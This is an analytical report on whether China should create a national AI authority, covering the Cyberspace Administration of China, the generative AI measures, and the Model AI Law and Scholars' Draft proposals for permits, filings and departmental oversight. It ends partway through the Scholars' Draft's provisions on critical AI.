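# Should China create a national AI authority or rely on its existing departments?

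## How China divides the oversight of AI today

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules for particular uses, and several government departments share responsibility for enforcing them. As of early November 2026, the country had no national law covering AI as a whole and no agency devoted to it. The legislature and the government both included work on such a law in their plans for the year, and Chinese legal scholars have drafted proposals for it.

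Scholars disagree about who should oversee AI. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, proposed a new central body, the National AI Office. Another group, which includes Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, would leave supervision with existing departments. Much depends on what sort of body a new authority would be. Some Chinese bodies that deal with AI belong to the Communist Party and some to the government, and the most active regulator belongs to both.

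### Party policy and government administration

China's central government is the State Council, made up of the premier, vice-premiers and state councillors, with ministries and commissions below them. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the science ministry, the industry ministry and the national planning commission among its constituent departments. The Communist Party has its own hierarchy, with the Central Committee and its Political Bureau (the Politburo) near the top. Party leaders set policy direction, and the State Council's departments turn it into plans, rules, budgets and inspections. Most ministers are senior party members, so party decisions reach ministries through their own leaders as well as from above.

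The leadership also redesigns the party and state hierarchies together. The last large reorganisation plan, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》* (2023), covers the party's central bodies, the legislature, the State Council and the national political advisory body. Anyone proposing a new AI authority therefore has to decide which hierarchy it would belong to.

A recent plan for AI in schools gives an example of how policy passes from higher bodies to ministries. In April 2026 the Ministry of Education issued an action plan on AI and education, *教育部等五部门关于印发《“人工智能+教育”行动计划》的通知* (2026), with the planning commission, the industry and science ministries and the National Data Administration. They based it on two higher-level documents: the national education strategy to 2035 and the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy.

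Plans of this kind mostly direct officials. How much a document matters to companies depends on its legal rank. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sort Chinese rules into four tiers in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. The highest tier is laws from the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature. The second is the State Council's administrative regulations, the third is departmental rules and local regulations, and the fourth is the notices and opinions that lawyers call normative documents. Nearly all the rules written specifically for AI are in the third or fourth tier.

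A department's rank limits what it can do on its own. Under China's licensing law, a ministry's rule cannot create a new kind of permit; that takes a law or a State Council instrument. The permit system in Zhou Hui's draft would therefore need legislation, or at least action by the State Council, whichever body ran it.

### Five kinds of body

A party commission or leading group is a body of senior officials that sets policy for a field and directs the ministries in it. Its members usually run other party or state organs and meet from time to time. Leading groups are the older form, and the party has upgraded several to commissions. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for all such bodies. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), the Politburo wanted them to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks,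 and to "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". The warning probably means that some of them had done this.

Since a commission's members have other jobs, it needs an office to handle its daily business. Article 14 of the party's regulations on its working bodies, which the Central Committee revised in November 2025, gives the office this role and lets it carry out specific management duties where other provisions assign them (full text in People's Daily, 2025). Under Article 11, the office can also issue party rules and documents within its authority. These traditionally applied only within the party. The party has increasingly used them in areas it once left to the state, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

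Most foreign readers take "regulator" to mean a state agency with its own enforcement powers. A law or a State Council decision puts such an agency in charge of a field, where it makes rules, inspects companies and punishes violations. A company that objects to a decision can normally ask for a review within the government (administrative reconsideration) or go to court.

A coordination mechanism is a standing arrangement through which departments agree on plans and rules while each keeps its own powers. It may have a name and regular meetings, but no powers over companies. A lead department is an existing department that takes charge of a task several others share. It does the drafting, convenes the others and follows up with them for answers, using only the powers it already had.

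Article 5 of the Communist Party of China's 2017 trial regulations on its working bodies (*中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*) ruled out a new standing office wherever an existing party body could lead the work or a coordination mechanism could handle it. The 2025 version drops that clause but keeps a cap on the total number of party bodies. A new office may be somewhat easier to justify than before, but it would still have to fit under the cap.

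| Kind of body | Issue binding rules? | Grant permits? | Inspect? | Fine? | Overrule a ministry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party commission or leading group | Its decisions bind officials; it does not normally make rules for companies | No, though it may have the last word in a special review | It checks ministries' work | No | Yes, through the party hierarchy |
| Office that serves it | Party rules and documents only | Only with separate authorisation | It checks how others carry out decisions | Only with separate authorisation | Only with the commission behind it |
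| State agency with enforcement powers | Yes, in its own field | Yes, where a law or the State Council provides for them | Yes | Yes, within legal limits | No |
| Coordination mechanism | No; its members issue rules jointly | No | No; its members do, sometimes together | No | No |
| Lead department | In its own field, or jointly with others | In its own field | In its own field | In its own field | No; it needs agreement or a decision from above |

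The table shows the usual arrangement, which a particular law can change. Most important for the debate about AI, different bodies normally hold power over ministries and power over companies. A regulator can fine a chatbot provider but cannot make another ministry give up its share of the work. A commission can settle a dispute between two ministries, though it does not fine providers. When the rules of two departments conflict, the State Council decides between them.

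China uses cybersecurity review to screen certain technology purchases and foreign share listings for security risks. The procedure combines several of the five kinds. A coordination mechanism brings the relevant authorities together, one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), houses the review office, and a party commission leads the process and gives final approval.

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

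The CAC does not fit any single row of the table. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a small office within the party and government's propaganda system. In February 2014 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chaired the first meeting of a new party leading group on cybersecurity, and the internet office merged with the group's office. That August the State Council's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) put the reorganised body in charge of internet content nationwide, including supervision and law enforcement.

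In March 2018 the party raised the leading group to a commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, interviewed by Kuo for *In a League of Its Own* (2023), described it as a top-level decision-making body that groups the heads of all important party and state bodies. A State Council notice of the same month described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it under the party's Central Committee. The CAC uses one name as the commission's office and the other as a state regulator. DigiChina presumes that the office and the regulator also share staff, but the CAC publishes too little about itself to confirm this.

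Under its state name, the CAC does nearly everything in the table's third row. It has issued departmental rules since 2017, usually after public comment, and it licenses online news services. It can also impose large penalties. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of DiDi. It then ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps, and in 2022 it fined the company US$1.2 billion. It withheld the full decision, citing national security.

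The CAC is less accountable than an ordinary ministry. DigiChina found that, as of August 2022, it had not published its budget, an annual report on open government information, or the document that sets out an agency's duties, structure and staffing. It was also unclear whether a company could sue the CAC. In 2019 a court held that its local counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but the Shanghai counterpart was a defendant in a 2020 case and seems not to have contested its status. DigiChina could not find a case against the central body.

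The CAC's power to overrule a ministry is less certain. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 authorise it to plan and coordinate the work of other regulators, but not to command them. According to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the party group met irregularly in the early years and the CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, including the propaganda department and the public security ministry. But the CAC has sometimes acted alone. Days after it opened the DiDi review, it published a draft rule to extend such reviews to foreign listings, although it had written the original rule jointly with other regulators.

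A ministry that resists the CAC risks having the commission side with the CAC. It is unknown how often this happens. As of 2022, DigiChina had found no public report of any commission meeting.

### What each department does about AI

The CAC is the main AI regulator. It wrote or led most of the AI-specific rules and runs two procedures that are important to companies: security assessment and algorithm filing. Filing means registering a product or algorithm with a regulator. It is legally different from getting a permit, but the difference is smaller in practice because providers of covered services must file before launch. Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 2,500 entries in the CAC's registry by August 2024. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview from 2026, reports that enforcement has become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began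 a national campaign against unlawful AI applications that targeted missing filings and unlabelled AI-generated content, among other things, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write technical standards. It also co-issued the ethics review rules in force since March 2026, which require organisations to set up internal ethics committees and send some high-risk projects to outside experts. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy, but the 2023 reorganisation narrowed its role. According to China Daily's *重磅!国务院机构改革方案公布* (2023), the ministry kept basic research, national laboratories and research integrity, while planning for high-tech industry moved to the industry ministry.

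The Ministry of Public Security handles AI-enabled fraud, crimes that use deepfakes, and other cybercrime, often together with the CAC. The State Administration for Market Regulation covers competition and consumer protection, including algorithms that discriminate between customers, exaggerated claims about what AI products can do, and businesses that exploit the name of a well-known AI model.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body, supports the building of AI infrastructure. It also takes part in foreign cooperation. In July 2026, it and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas, from data and computing power to governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages, works on the supply and sharing of data, including data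 for training AI.

Industry regulators also oversee AI. The health and drug authorities supervise it in medicine, and the financial regulator supervises it in banking and insurance. Local governments carry out national policy in their own areas. Legal 500 describes the CAC as the central coordinator of these bodies, but most of them answer to the State Council and have legal powers that do not come from the CAC, so their cooperation depends partly on negotiation.

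### A rule that seven bodies issued together

The rule on generative AI shows how departments share authority on paper. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, 2023) apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or internal use that never reaches the public.

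The CAC adopted the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023. Six other bodies then agreed to them: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The heads of all seven signed the text on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. In the table's terms, the CAC was the lead department, and it needed the others' consent to issue a joint rule.

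Article 16 assigns supervision to eight kinds of department, the seven signatories plus the press and publication authorities, and requires each to manage generative AI "according to their respective duties". It also includes "and other departments", which leaves room for bodies such as the market regulator. Only Article 20 gives the CAC a task by name. When a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC notifies the relevant institutions so that they take technical measures against it.

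Under Article 17, a company whose public chatbot could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Article 19 lets the competent departments inspect the company and ask where its training data came from, how large the data set is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The text has no rule for which department inspects first, or for what happens if two of them want different changes to the same model.

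Article 21 of the measures refers departments to the penalties in four existing laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and the measures add no fines of their own. Where those laws have no penalty, a department can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the department can suspend the service. Similarly, under Article 23 a provider needs a permit only where a law or administrative regulation already requires one.

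Supporters of the present arrangement can fairly point out that seven bodies agreed on a rule for a new technology within months of ChatGPT's release. A critic would answer that they agreed by leaving out the hard question of who decides when departments differ. The rule is evidence for both views, but finding out how often departments clash over a company would require enforcement records.

### One word for safety and security

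The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It covers protection against accidents and malfunctions as well as against enemies, crime and political threats. Translators have to choose one of the two English words, and their choice can make a Chinese text seem closer to foreign debates about AI safety than it is, or further from them.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the generative AI measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China use it in more than one sense. In Article 1 it is part of "national security". In Article 13, which requires providers to keep their services *anquan*, stable and continuous, it means something close to safe and reliable. Article 17 requires an *anquan* assessment of services that could sway public opinion, so "security assessment" is the better translation there. Similarly, a standards committee with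 "information security" in its name published the AI Safety Governance Framework, and both names use *anquan* in Chinese.

*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the meaning affects which departments oversee AI. Work on model failures and loss of human control could go to a technical body or to the science and industry ministries. Work on threats to the state draws in the police, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the country's intelligence service. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). An official who asks for stronger AI *anquan* may want either kind of work, or both, so a department can claim a role by choosing the meaning that suits it. The Central Committee's July 2024 call for an oversight system for AI *anquan* was ambiguous in the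 same way.

### What an expert draft law is

The two proposals for an AI law are expert drafts. Scholars write such drafts in the form of a statute, sometimes at a government office's request, and usually publish them with an explanation. The drafts have no legal force, and the legislature has no duty to consider them. An official bill comes from a body entitled to submit one, such as the State Council, and becomes law only when the NPC or its Standing Committee passes it. No official draft of an AI law had appeared by the time of Legal 500's 2026 overview.

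Expert drafts sometimes feed into legislation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of comments on the first version of Zhou Hui's draft, the editor Graham Webster noted that their influence can be visible in the bill the legislature later publishes. He also described an earlier privacy law draft, little of which is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team that included Zhou Hanhua, another scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to work on a privacy law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the draft no longer suited the purpose.

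The question of who should be in charge also came up over personal data protection. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalled that Zhou Hanhua had argued for a new agency. The 2021 law instead made the CAC the coordinator and left supervision divided among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and others.

One precedent is weak evidence, and that draft came sixteen years before the law. The AI drafts may fare better because they were written after the government had announced that it would work on legislation. However, AI has changed a great deal since 2023, and the first AI draft was not expected to last. Its drafters offered it as a reference for legislators and planned a version 2.0 from the start.

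## The Model AI Law and its National AI Office

Zhou Hui's group published the first version of its draft Model AI Law on 15 August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains the Chinese text and an English translation arranged by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The draft's 73 articles mention the National AI Office by name only once, in Article 12. Elsewhere they call it "the state body responsible for AI", and most of its powers appear under that description.

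### One office for development and management

Article 12 makes the office "the governing body responsible for AI development and management". The office would therefore promote AI as well as regulate it, and some people worry that this would make it too lenient with the companies it supervises.

The draft gives the office few means to carry out the promotion half of its job. Chapter 2 covers computing power, data, university courses and public funding, but it assigns these tasks to "the State", local governments and other institutions, never to the office. The office's duties, listed in Article 51, are regulatory. Without subsidies or computing power to hand out, the office would mostly be a regulator, and the planning commission and the industry and science ministries could presumably go on promoting AI as they do now.

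Other departments also keep their roles in overseeing AI. Under Article 12, they and the relevant departments of the military are to cooperate closely with the office and do their AI work "based on their respective responsibilities", but the article doesn't list those responsibilities. The office therefore gets no express power over military AI. But the draft doesn't exempt military AI from the law, since Article 2 applies to all AI research, supply and use in China. Han Xuzhi, a legal scholar in Shanghai, argued for an explicit exemption in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays on AI legislation. Han argued that the armed forces need separate rules because they could hardly report to a civilian regulator or accept its direct supervision.

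Article 12 provides for AI authorities below the national office, in the provinces, provincial capitals, cities with special economic zones and some other large cities. It does not specify whether these would report to the national office or to their local governments.

### The Negative List

The office's strongest power is to decide which AI products need its permission. Under Article 23, it takes the lead in writing a Negative List of AI products and services and updates it periodically. Anything on the list is still allowed, but a company needs a permit for it. For anything else, the provider only has to file information about the product.

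Whether an AI goes on the list depends on how important it is to the economy and society, and on how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it, or unlawfully obtained or used it. The second test covers hostile acts and misuse but not mistakes in ordinary use, which are the main danger with much medical AI. A model that makes such mistakes might still qualify because of its importance.

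The draft gives no examples of what the list would contain. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed this out in Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, the DigiChina forum on version 1.0. He thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on the list's exact contents, and noted that the draft did not explain how the list related to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned in the same forum that a long or vague list could hold back the technology the drafters wanted to encourage. According to Jason Zhou, the drafters explained that a list balances safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line.

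The timing could also be awkward, because Article 73 requires the office to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. The office would therefore have to exist and agree on the list with other departments before the law that gives it its powers was in force.

Article 59 also lets the office put foreign organisations or people on the list, and restrict or prohibit their AI activities in China, if they use AI in a way that harms Chinese citizens, national security or the public interest. The same list would then contain both risky products and foreign organisations or people, which call for quite different judgements.

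### A permit for a hospital model

Suppose a Chinese company wants to release a large model that reads hospital scans and suggests diagnoses, and the office has put such models on the Negative List.

The company should have dealt with the office long before release, because Article 24 requires a permit before research and development as well as before a product goes to users. Article 26 asks for the same documents in both cases, including a security assessment report and evidence of how the company's risk management works in practice. It is hard to see how a company could assess a model it has not started to build. The drafters may have had a plan or a prototype in mind, but the article does not set lighter requirements for early research.

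To get the permit for release, a company must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs full-time staff who understand quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It must also have systems for data security and ethics review, technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could apply if a Chinese citizen headed it.

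If the office accepts the application on 1 June, Article 27 gives it 10 working days, until about mid-June, for a preliminary review of whether the documents are complete. It can ask for corrections, and if the company does not make them and has no good reason, the application counts as withdrawn. The office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, by 16 July. With its head's approval, it can take 10 more days, until 26 July, if it tells the company why. The preliminary review falls inside the 45 days, so the longest wait is 55 days from acceptance.

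Fifty-five days is a short time to judge a diagnostic model if the office wants to test it as well as review documents about it. Without a large technical staff, the office would probably depend on the company's own assessment or on outside testers. The draft also has no rule for a missed deadline, so a company that heard nothing by 26 July would have neither a permit nor a refusal it could challenge.

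If the office refuses a permit, it must give its reasons in writing. If it grants one, the permit states how long it lasts and what it covers, and the company displays the permit number prominently on the product. Members of the public can report violations to the office or ask it to explain anything they doubt about a listed product.

The company has to apply again if it goes beyond the permit's scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. Extending the model from adults to children would almost certainly require a new application. It is less clear whether routine retraining would, because Article 29 doesn't specify how much the risk must change. Developers update large models often, so if a cautious company applied for every update, the office could spend much of its time on models it had already approved.

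A company can apply to renew its permit from six months before it expires. The draft does not specify how long permits last. A shorter term would let the office re-examine the model regularly but give the company less certainty.

The company would also have to satisfy authorities other than the office. The health and drug regulators already supervise AI in medicine, and Article 12 does not end that supervision. Article 52 adds a security review for AI that could affect national security. The review's result is final, but the article does not identify the reviewer. A company could presumably need all of these approvals, and the draft does not set their order.

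### Supervision after release

Article 51 gives the office the everyday powers of a regulator. It writes rules and guidance and organises standards for ethics, safety and management. It arranges the monitoring, evaluation and auditing of AI technology, and it sets up systems for risk warnings and emergencies. It also receives complaints, investigates unlawful conduct and educates the public about AI ethics and safety.

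Suppose hospitals discover, months after release, that the model misses tumours in one type of scan. If this counts as a security incident, Article 34 requires the company to act at once, inform users, and report what happened and how it responded. The company need not inform users if its measures prevent any real harm to them, but the office can still order it to do so.

The office or a local AI authority can then summon the company to a meeting under Article 54. It can require the company to fix the fault, explain how it develops and manages the service, or hire professionals to audit it. A company that promises to fix the fault by a deadline and can prevent harm in the meantime may be able to keep the model running. The office can still order a suspension if it thinks the model may do harm.

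Article 28 also lets the office suspend the permit for a listed product and set a deadline for corrections if the company has broken the law and had a major security incident, several smaller ones or repeated penalties. The office can revoke the permit if the company misses the deadline, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension.

The office also has gentler tools. Under Article 55, it lists minor violations that it will handle through criticism, guidance and discussion, without penalties. Under Article 56, it creates a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision, and decides who may join and how much to reduce their duties and liability. The hospital company might want to try its model there first, although it is unclear whether a place in the sandbox would replace a permit.

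Article 57 directs the office to build specialist enforcement teams and technical expertise, which it would need for almost all the duties described above. The article also makes the office responsible for setting up oversight of its own enforcement. Courts and higher authorities could still check its work, but the draft does not create an independent board or inspector to do so.

### Fines and exemptions

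| Breach | What the office can order | Largest fine on the company | Fine on the people responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a duty of developers or providers (Article 61) | Correction, surrender of illegal gains, suspension or end of the service | 1 million yuan, if the company refuses to correct the breach | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| A serious breach of the same duties (Article 61) | Correction, surrender of illegal gains, suspension of business | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
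| Developing or providing listed AI without a permit, or beyond its scope (Article 63) | An end to the activity | 4% of the previous year's revenue | None |
| Filing with false or hidden information (Article 64) | Cancellation of the filing, a warning, public criticism | 100,000 yuan, in serious cases | None |

If the hospital company had revenue of 2 billion yuan last year, the 4% limit would be 80 million yuan. For a company with revenue of 300 million yuan, it would be only 12 million, but in a serious case the office could presumably use the fixed limit of 50 million instead. The two limits are equal at revenue of 1.25 billion yuan. For a serious breach, the office can also ask other authorities to cancel the company's business permits or business licence.

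Article 63 sets the fine for working without a permit only as a percentage, 4% of the previous year's revenue. The office could therefore stop the work of a new company that had no revenue that year, but could not fine it under that article.

Some cross-references in the penalty articles are wrong. Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50. As written, Article 61 leaves out the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release and includes Article 51, which contains the office's own duties. Article 63 cites Article 32, on the public's right to ask for explanations, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The drafters could easily correct these errors, but the office would have trouble applying the articles as they stand.

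Article 69 could matter more to companies than any of the maximum fines. If a company breaks the law but its compliance programme passes an evaluation, the authorities treat the breach as minor and waive the punishment. Because the article sets no limit on how serious the breach can be, a large company with a good compliance department might rarely pay a fine.

### Power over other state bodies

Under Article 70, if a state body fails to perform its duties under the law, either its superior or the office can order it to correct the failure, and the officials responsible face discipline. Read broadly, the article would let the office give orders to a ministry, which an ordinary regulator cannot do.

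The power is probably narrower than that, because it applies only to duties in this law, and other departments have few beyond cooperating with the office. Article 68 of the Personal Information Protection Law has almost the same wording for state bodies that neglect their duties to protect personal data, yet several departments still share privacy supervision. The office could perhaps order a city government to carry out a safety assessment it had skipped for its own AI service. The office is much less likely to be able to make the industry ministry give up one of its own approval procedures.

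### What version 1.0 leaves open

Article 12 of the Model AI Law treats the National AI Office as a body that already exists, but no article creates it. The draft does not specify the office's rank, staff size, budget or parent body. The office could report directly to the State Council, sit inside a ministry, or share its staff with a party office, as the CAC appears to do. Its Chinese name, 国家人工智能办公室, follows the pattern of the CAC's government name, 国家互联网信息办公室. The similarity is weak evidence that the drafters had the CAC in mind.

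The draft does not mention a party commission either, so the office might have no senior party body to back it in disputes with ministries. Some of these details would normally go in a separate document on an agency's structure and staffing, so it is not strange that a statute omits them, but it is impossible to judge how strong the office would be without them.

The more serious omission is that no article repeals the CAC's rules or reduces its powers. Providers of covered services already file with the CAC before launch. Article 44 of the draft would have providers of unlisted products file within 10 working days after launch, with a "government body with authority over the matter", which could mean the new office, a local AI authority or the CAC. A chatbot provider could therefore have to file with one body before launch and another after it. Other articles refer companies to existing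 national rules for labels on synthetic content, security assessments and ethics reviews.

Contributors to Webster and Zhou's forum saw the problem at once. Shi thought the office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law should also limit the authority of existing bodies with a stake in AI. Version 1.0 does the first fairly well but not the second. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, expected overlapping filings and security assessments to make compliance harder.

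Qiheng Chen doubted that the boundary would be easy to draw, because existing regulators already have authority over issues such as competition and privacy and over the industries that use AI. In Chen's view, the first step is to identify which harms from AI existing laws cannot deal with. The hospital model would be a difficult case under this approach. Health authorities know how to handle its mistakes, which are a medical problem, but they may lack the expertise to deal with how a large model behaves after an update.

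The drafters had reason not to say which department would lose powers. That decision belongs to the leadership, not to scholars, and naming one might have antagonized departments that legislators would consult.

### Version 2.0 gives the authority new duties and fewer filings

The group revised its draft quickly. Version 1.1, released on 7 September 2023, specified safety issues and the division of responsibilities, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024 at a conference held by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Internet Society of China with several universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

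The drafters explained their choices in an interview, European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*. About 20 people worked on version 2.0, among them legal scholars, industry professionals and staff of government research institutes, and they kept in constant touch with regulators. As in version 1.0, they wanted a dedicated national AI regulator with counterparts in provincial governments and some city governments, citing the broad scope of AI governance.

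Zhou Hui argued more fully in his essay for Yang and colleagues that a clearly identified authority would prevent duplicated supervision, which Chinese writers compare to "nine dragons" managing the same water. He called it the national AI authority rather than the National AI Office. Neither he nor the interviewed drafters explained its rank or what would happen to the CAC's powers.

Zhou also complained that China's existing AI rules have too low a legal rank and are limited in what they cover and how they can regulate. In the interview, the drafters similarly compared those rules to patches and their own law to a tailored suit. This is a good argument for a national law but not, by itself, for a new office, because the legislature could give the same powers to existing departments by statute.

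Version 2.0 added to the duties of the authority, which would now report on the development and governance of AI, set up an expert committee to study AI ethics and guide ethics reviews, and write compliance guidelines for developers of open-source AI, whose code or models others can freely use and adapt. The drafters also described broader grounds for the Negative List, including harm to social stability and the environment.

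However, the drafters reduced the number of companies that would have to deal with the authority. Version 1.0 had required every provider of an unlisted product to file. In version 2.0, according to Zhou, providers must file only once the product reaches a certain number of users, and companies that only do research and development outside the list need not file. Zhou was concerned that unclear risk categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. A small company with an AI tool for booking hospital appointments might now not have to deal with the authority until the tool had enough users. The company with the diagnostic model would still need a permit.

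Some decisions would belong to other bodies. The national intellectual property authority would write rules on the use of protected works in AI, and the State Council would set tax incentives for open-source projects. Version 2.0 also provides for AI special zones, where cities would have more freedom over AI governance and could pass special legislation with authorisation from the National People's Congress. If several large technology centres became zones, companies might face different rules in each, even with a single national regulator.

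Version 1.0 had no article on appeals, although general Chinese law usually allows them. Article 72 of version 2.0 lets developers and providers challenge a permit decision or a penalty through administrative reconsideration or in court. The drafters added that other people with a direct interest could use the same routes, for example to demand stricter supervision. A patient harmed by the hospital model might try to challenge the office this way.

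Wang and colleagues say the changes between the two versions shift towards incentives for innovation, citing tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. At least four of the five later appeared among the drafters of version 3.0, so they are not neutral observers, but the lighter filing rules support their description. The drafters kept advance permission for the riskiest AI, while the rival Scholars' Draft relies on special supervision of "critical AI" instead.

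### Version 3.0 adds a review of AI rules

The group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law, according to Yang Xingfang's *智能向善的新解法* (2025), a Legal Daily report. An English text followed in June. In their summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe the new version as a move from reacting to problems sector by sector to a more comprehensive law that anticipates them. Version 3.0 keeps permits and registration based on the Negative List.

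The summary calls for "technically capable supervisory bodies" and does not mention the National AI Office. The drafters probably have not abandoned the idea of a single authority. The summary of the previous version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), also refers to "regulatory bodies", and the drafters were then recommending one national regulator with local counterparts. Legal 500's 2026 overview still describes a dedicated AI regulator as part of the Model AI Law.

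The emphasis on technical ability suits the case of the hospital model, which a regulator would have less than two months to judge. Version 3.0 also includes a third-party evaluation system as part of its support for small and medium-sized companies. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing, but the authority would need enough expertise of its own to notice when they did it badly.

Several other additions concern companies and the public more than the authority. A "safe harbour" would limit liability for generative AI, particularly where the cause of the harm is uncertain. Ethics review would cover the whole life of an AI system, and the law would protect whistleblowers and give users rights. Whistleblowers could help a regulator that otherwise depends on what companies put in their applications.

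The policy adaptability assessment is the addition most relevant to other departments. It would require evaluating whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology and its risks. If the national authority carried out these assessments, it could question a CAC rule on chatbots or a health ministry rule on diagnostic software without taking over either department's powers. It would gain little if each department assessed its own rules. Zhou, Cao and colleagues do not make clear in their summary who would carry out the assessments.

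## The Scholars' Draft and its reliance on existing departments

Seven experts presented the other draft AI law in Beijing on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model AI Law came out. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that existing departments each supervise AI in their own field, under a coordination mechanism, with no new regulator. Six of the drafters work at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The ministry would keep its powers under this design.

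### One mechanism and many departments

Article 58 creates an "overall planning and coordination mechanism" for the state's work on AI. It would work with the departments to prepare national strategies, set up systems to supervise risks, and promote outside evaluation services. It would also help write detailed rules on ethics reviews, data labelling, the security of critical AI, grading and licence registration.

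Like other coordination mechanisms, the one in the draft would have no power over companies, and no article lets it give orders to departments. The draft doesn't identify its members or chair, who would do its daily work, or whether it would belong to the party or the government. With a vice-premier as chair and a permanent office, it could probably settle most arguments between ministries, which it could not do as an annual meeting of vice-ministers.

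Under Article 59, the relevant departments of the State Council supervise AI "within their respective areas of responsibility", and national regulations determine the duties of local departments down to county level. The Scholars' Draft calls all these bodies the "main oversight departments for AI".

The phrase "the main oversight department for AI" is easy to mistake for the name of an agency, because Chinese nouns do not show number and the English translation switches between "department" and "departments". Article 43 requires companies to report major security incidents to this department, so a company has to work out which ministry or local office that is.

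Article 59 of the Scholars' Draft closely resembles Article 60 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which names the CAC as coordinator and lists it separately from "the relevant departments of the State Council". Those departments are the only national bodies that Article 59 covers, and the Scholars' Draft does not mention the CAC. The omission is very unlikely to have been meant to exclude the main AI regulator, but a final law would need to make the CAC's position clear.

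Article 60 of the draft makes each department responsible for writing rules, guiding companies, organising risk assessments, investigating violations and handling complaints in its own industry. The Model AI Law gives its National AI Office much the same duties, so the drafts differ more on how many regulators there should be than on what a regulator should do.

The Scholars' Draft also gives the departments some of the work of promoting AI. They direct industry bodies to compile a catalogue of recommended models and coordinate data resources for the industry. If a computing centre faces serious risks or its operator can no longer run it, Article 16 lets a provincial or national department appoint another operator. The industry ministry, the planning commission and the National Data Administration could each argue that this was its job.

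### Critical AI

The drafters wanted to place light duties on most AI and heavier ones on a smaller class called critical AI. Articles 41 to 48 apply to ordinary AI as well as critical AI. Among other things, they require companies to assess risks before release, label AI-generated content and report major incidents. Wang and colleagues describe the draft as imposing compliance obligations only once a company's AI has been designated critical, but that is true only of the heavier duties.

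Article 50 defines critical AI by four categories:

- AI in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations add

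The third category has no numbers. It is also unclear whether a model must pass all three thresholds or only one, which would matter for a very capable model that few people use.

Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management unit, name a person responsible for protection and publish that person's contact details. They must plan safety measures alongside the product, prepare for emergencies, tell users about risks they find and assess the AI's security at least once a year. They must also report mergers, divisions and closures, so that someone remains responsible for a dangerous system after a company is sold.

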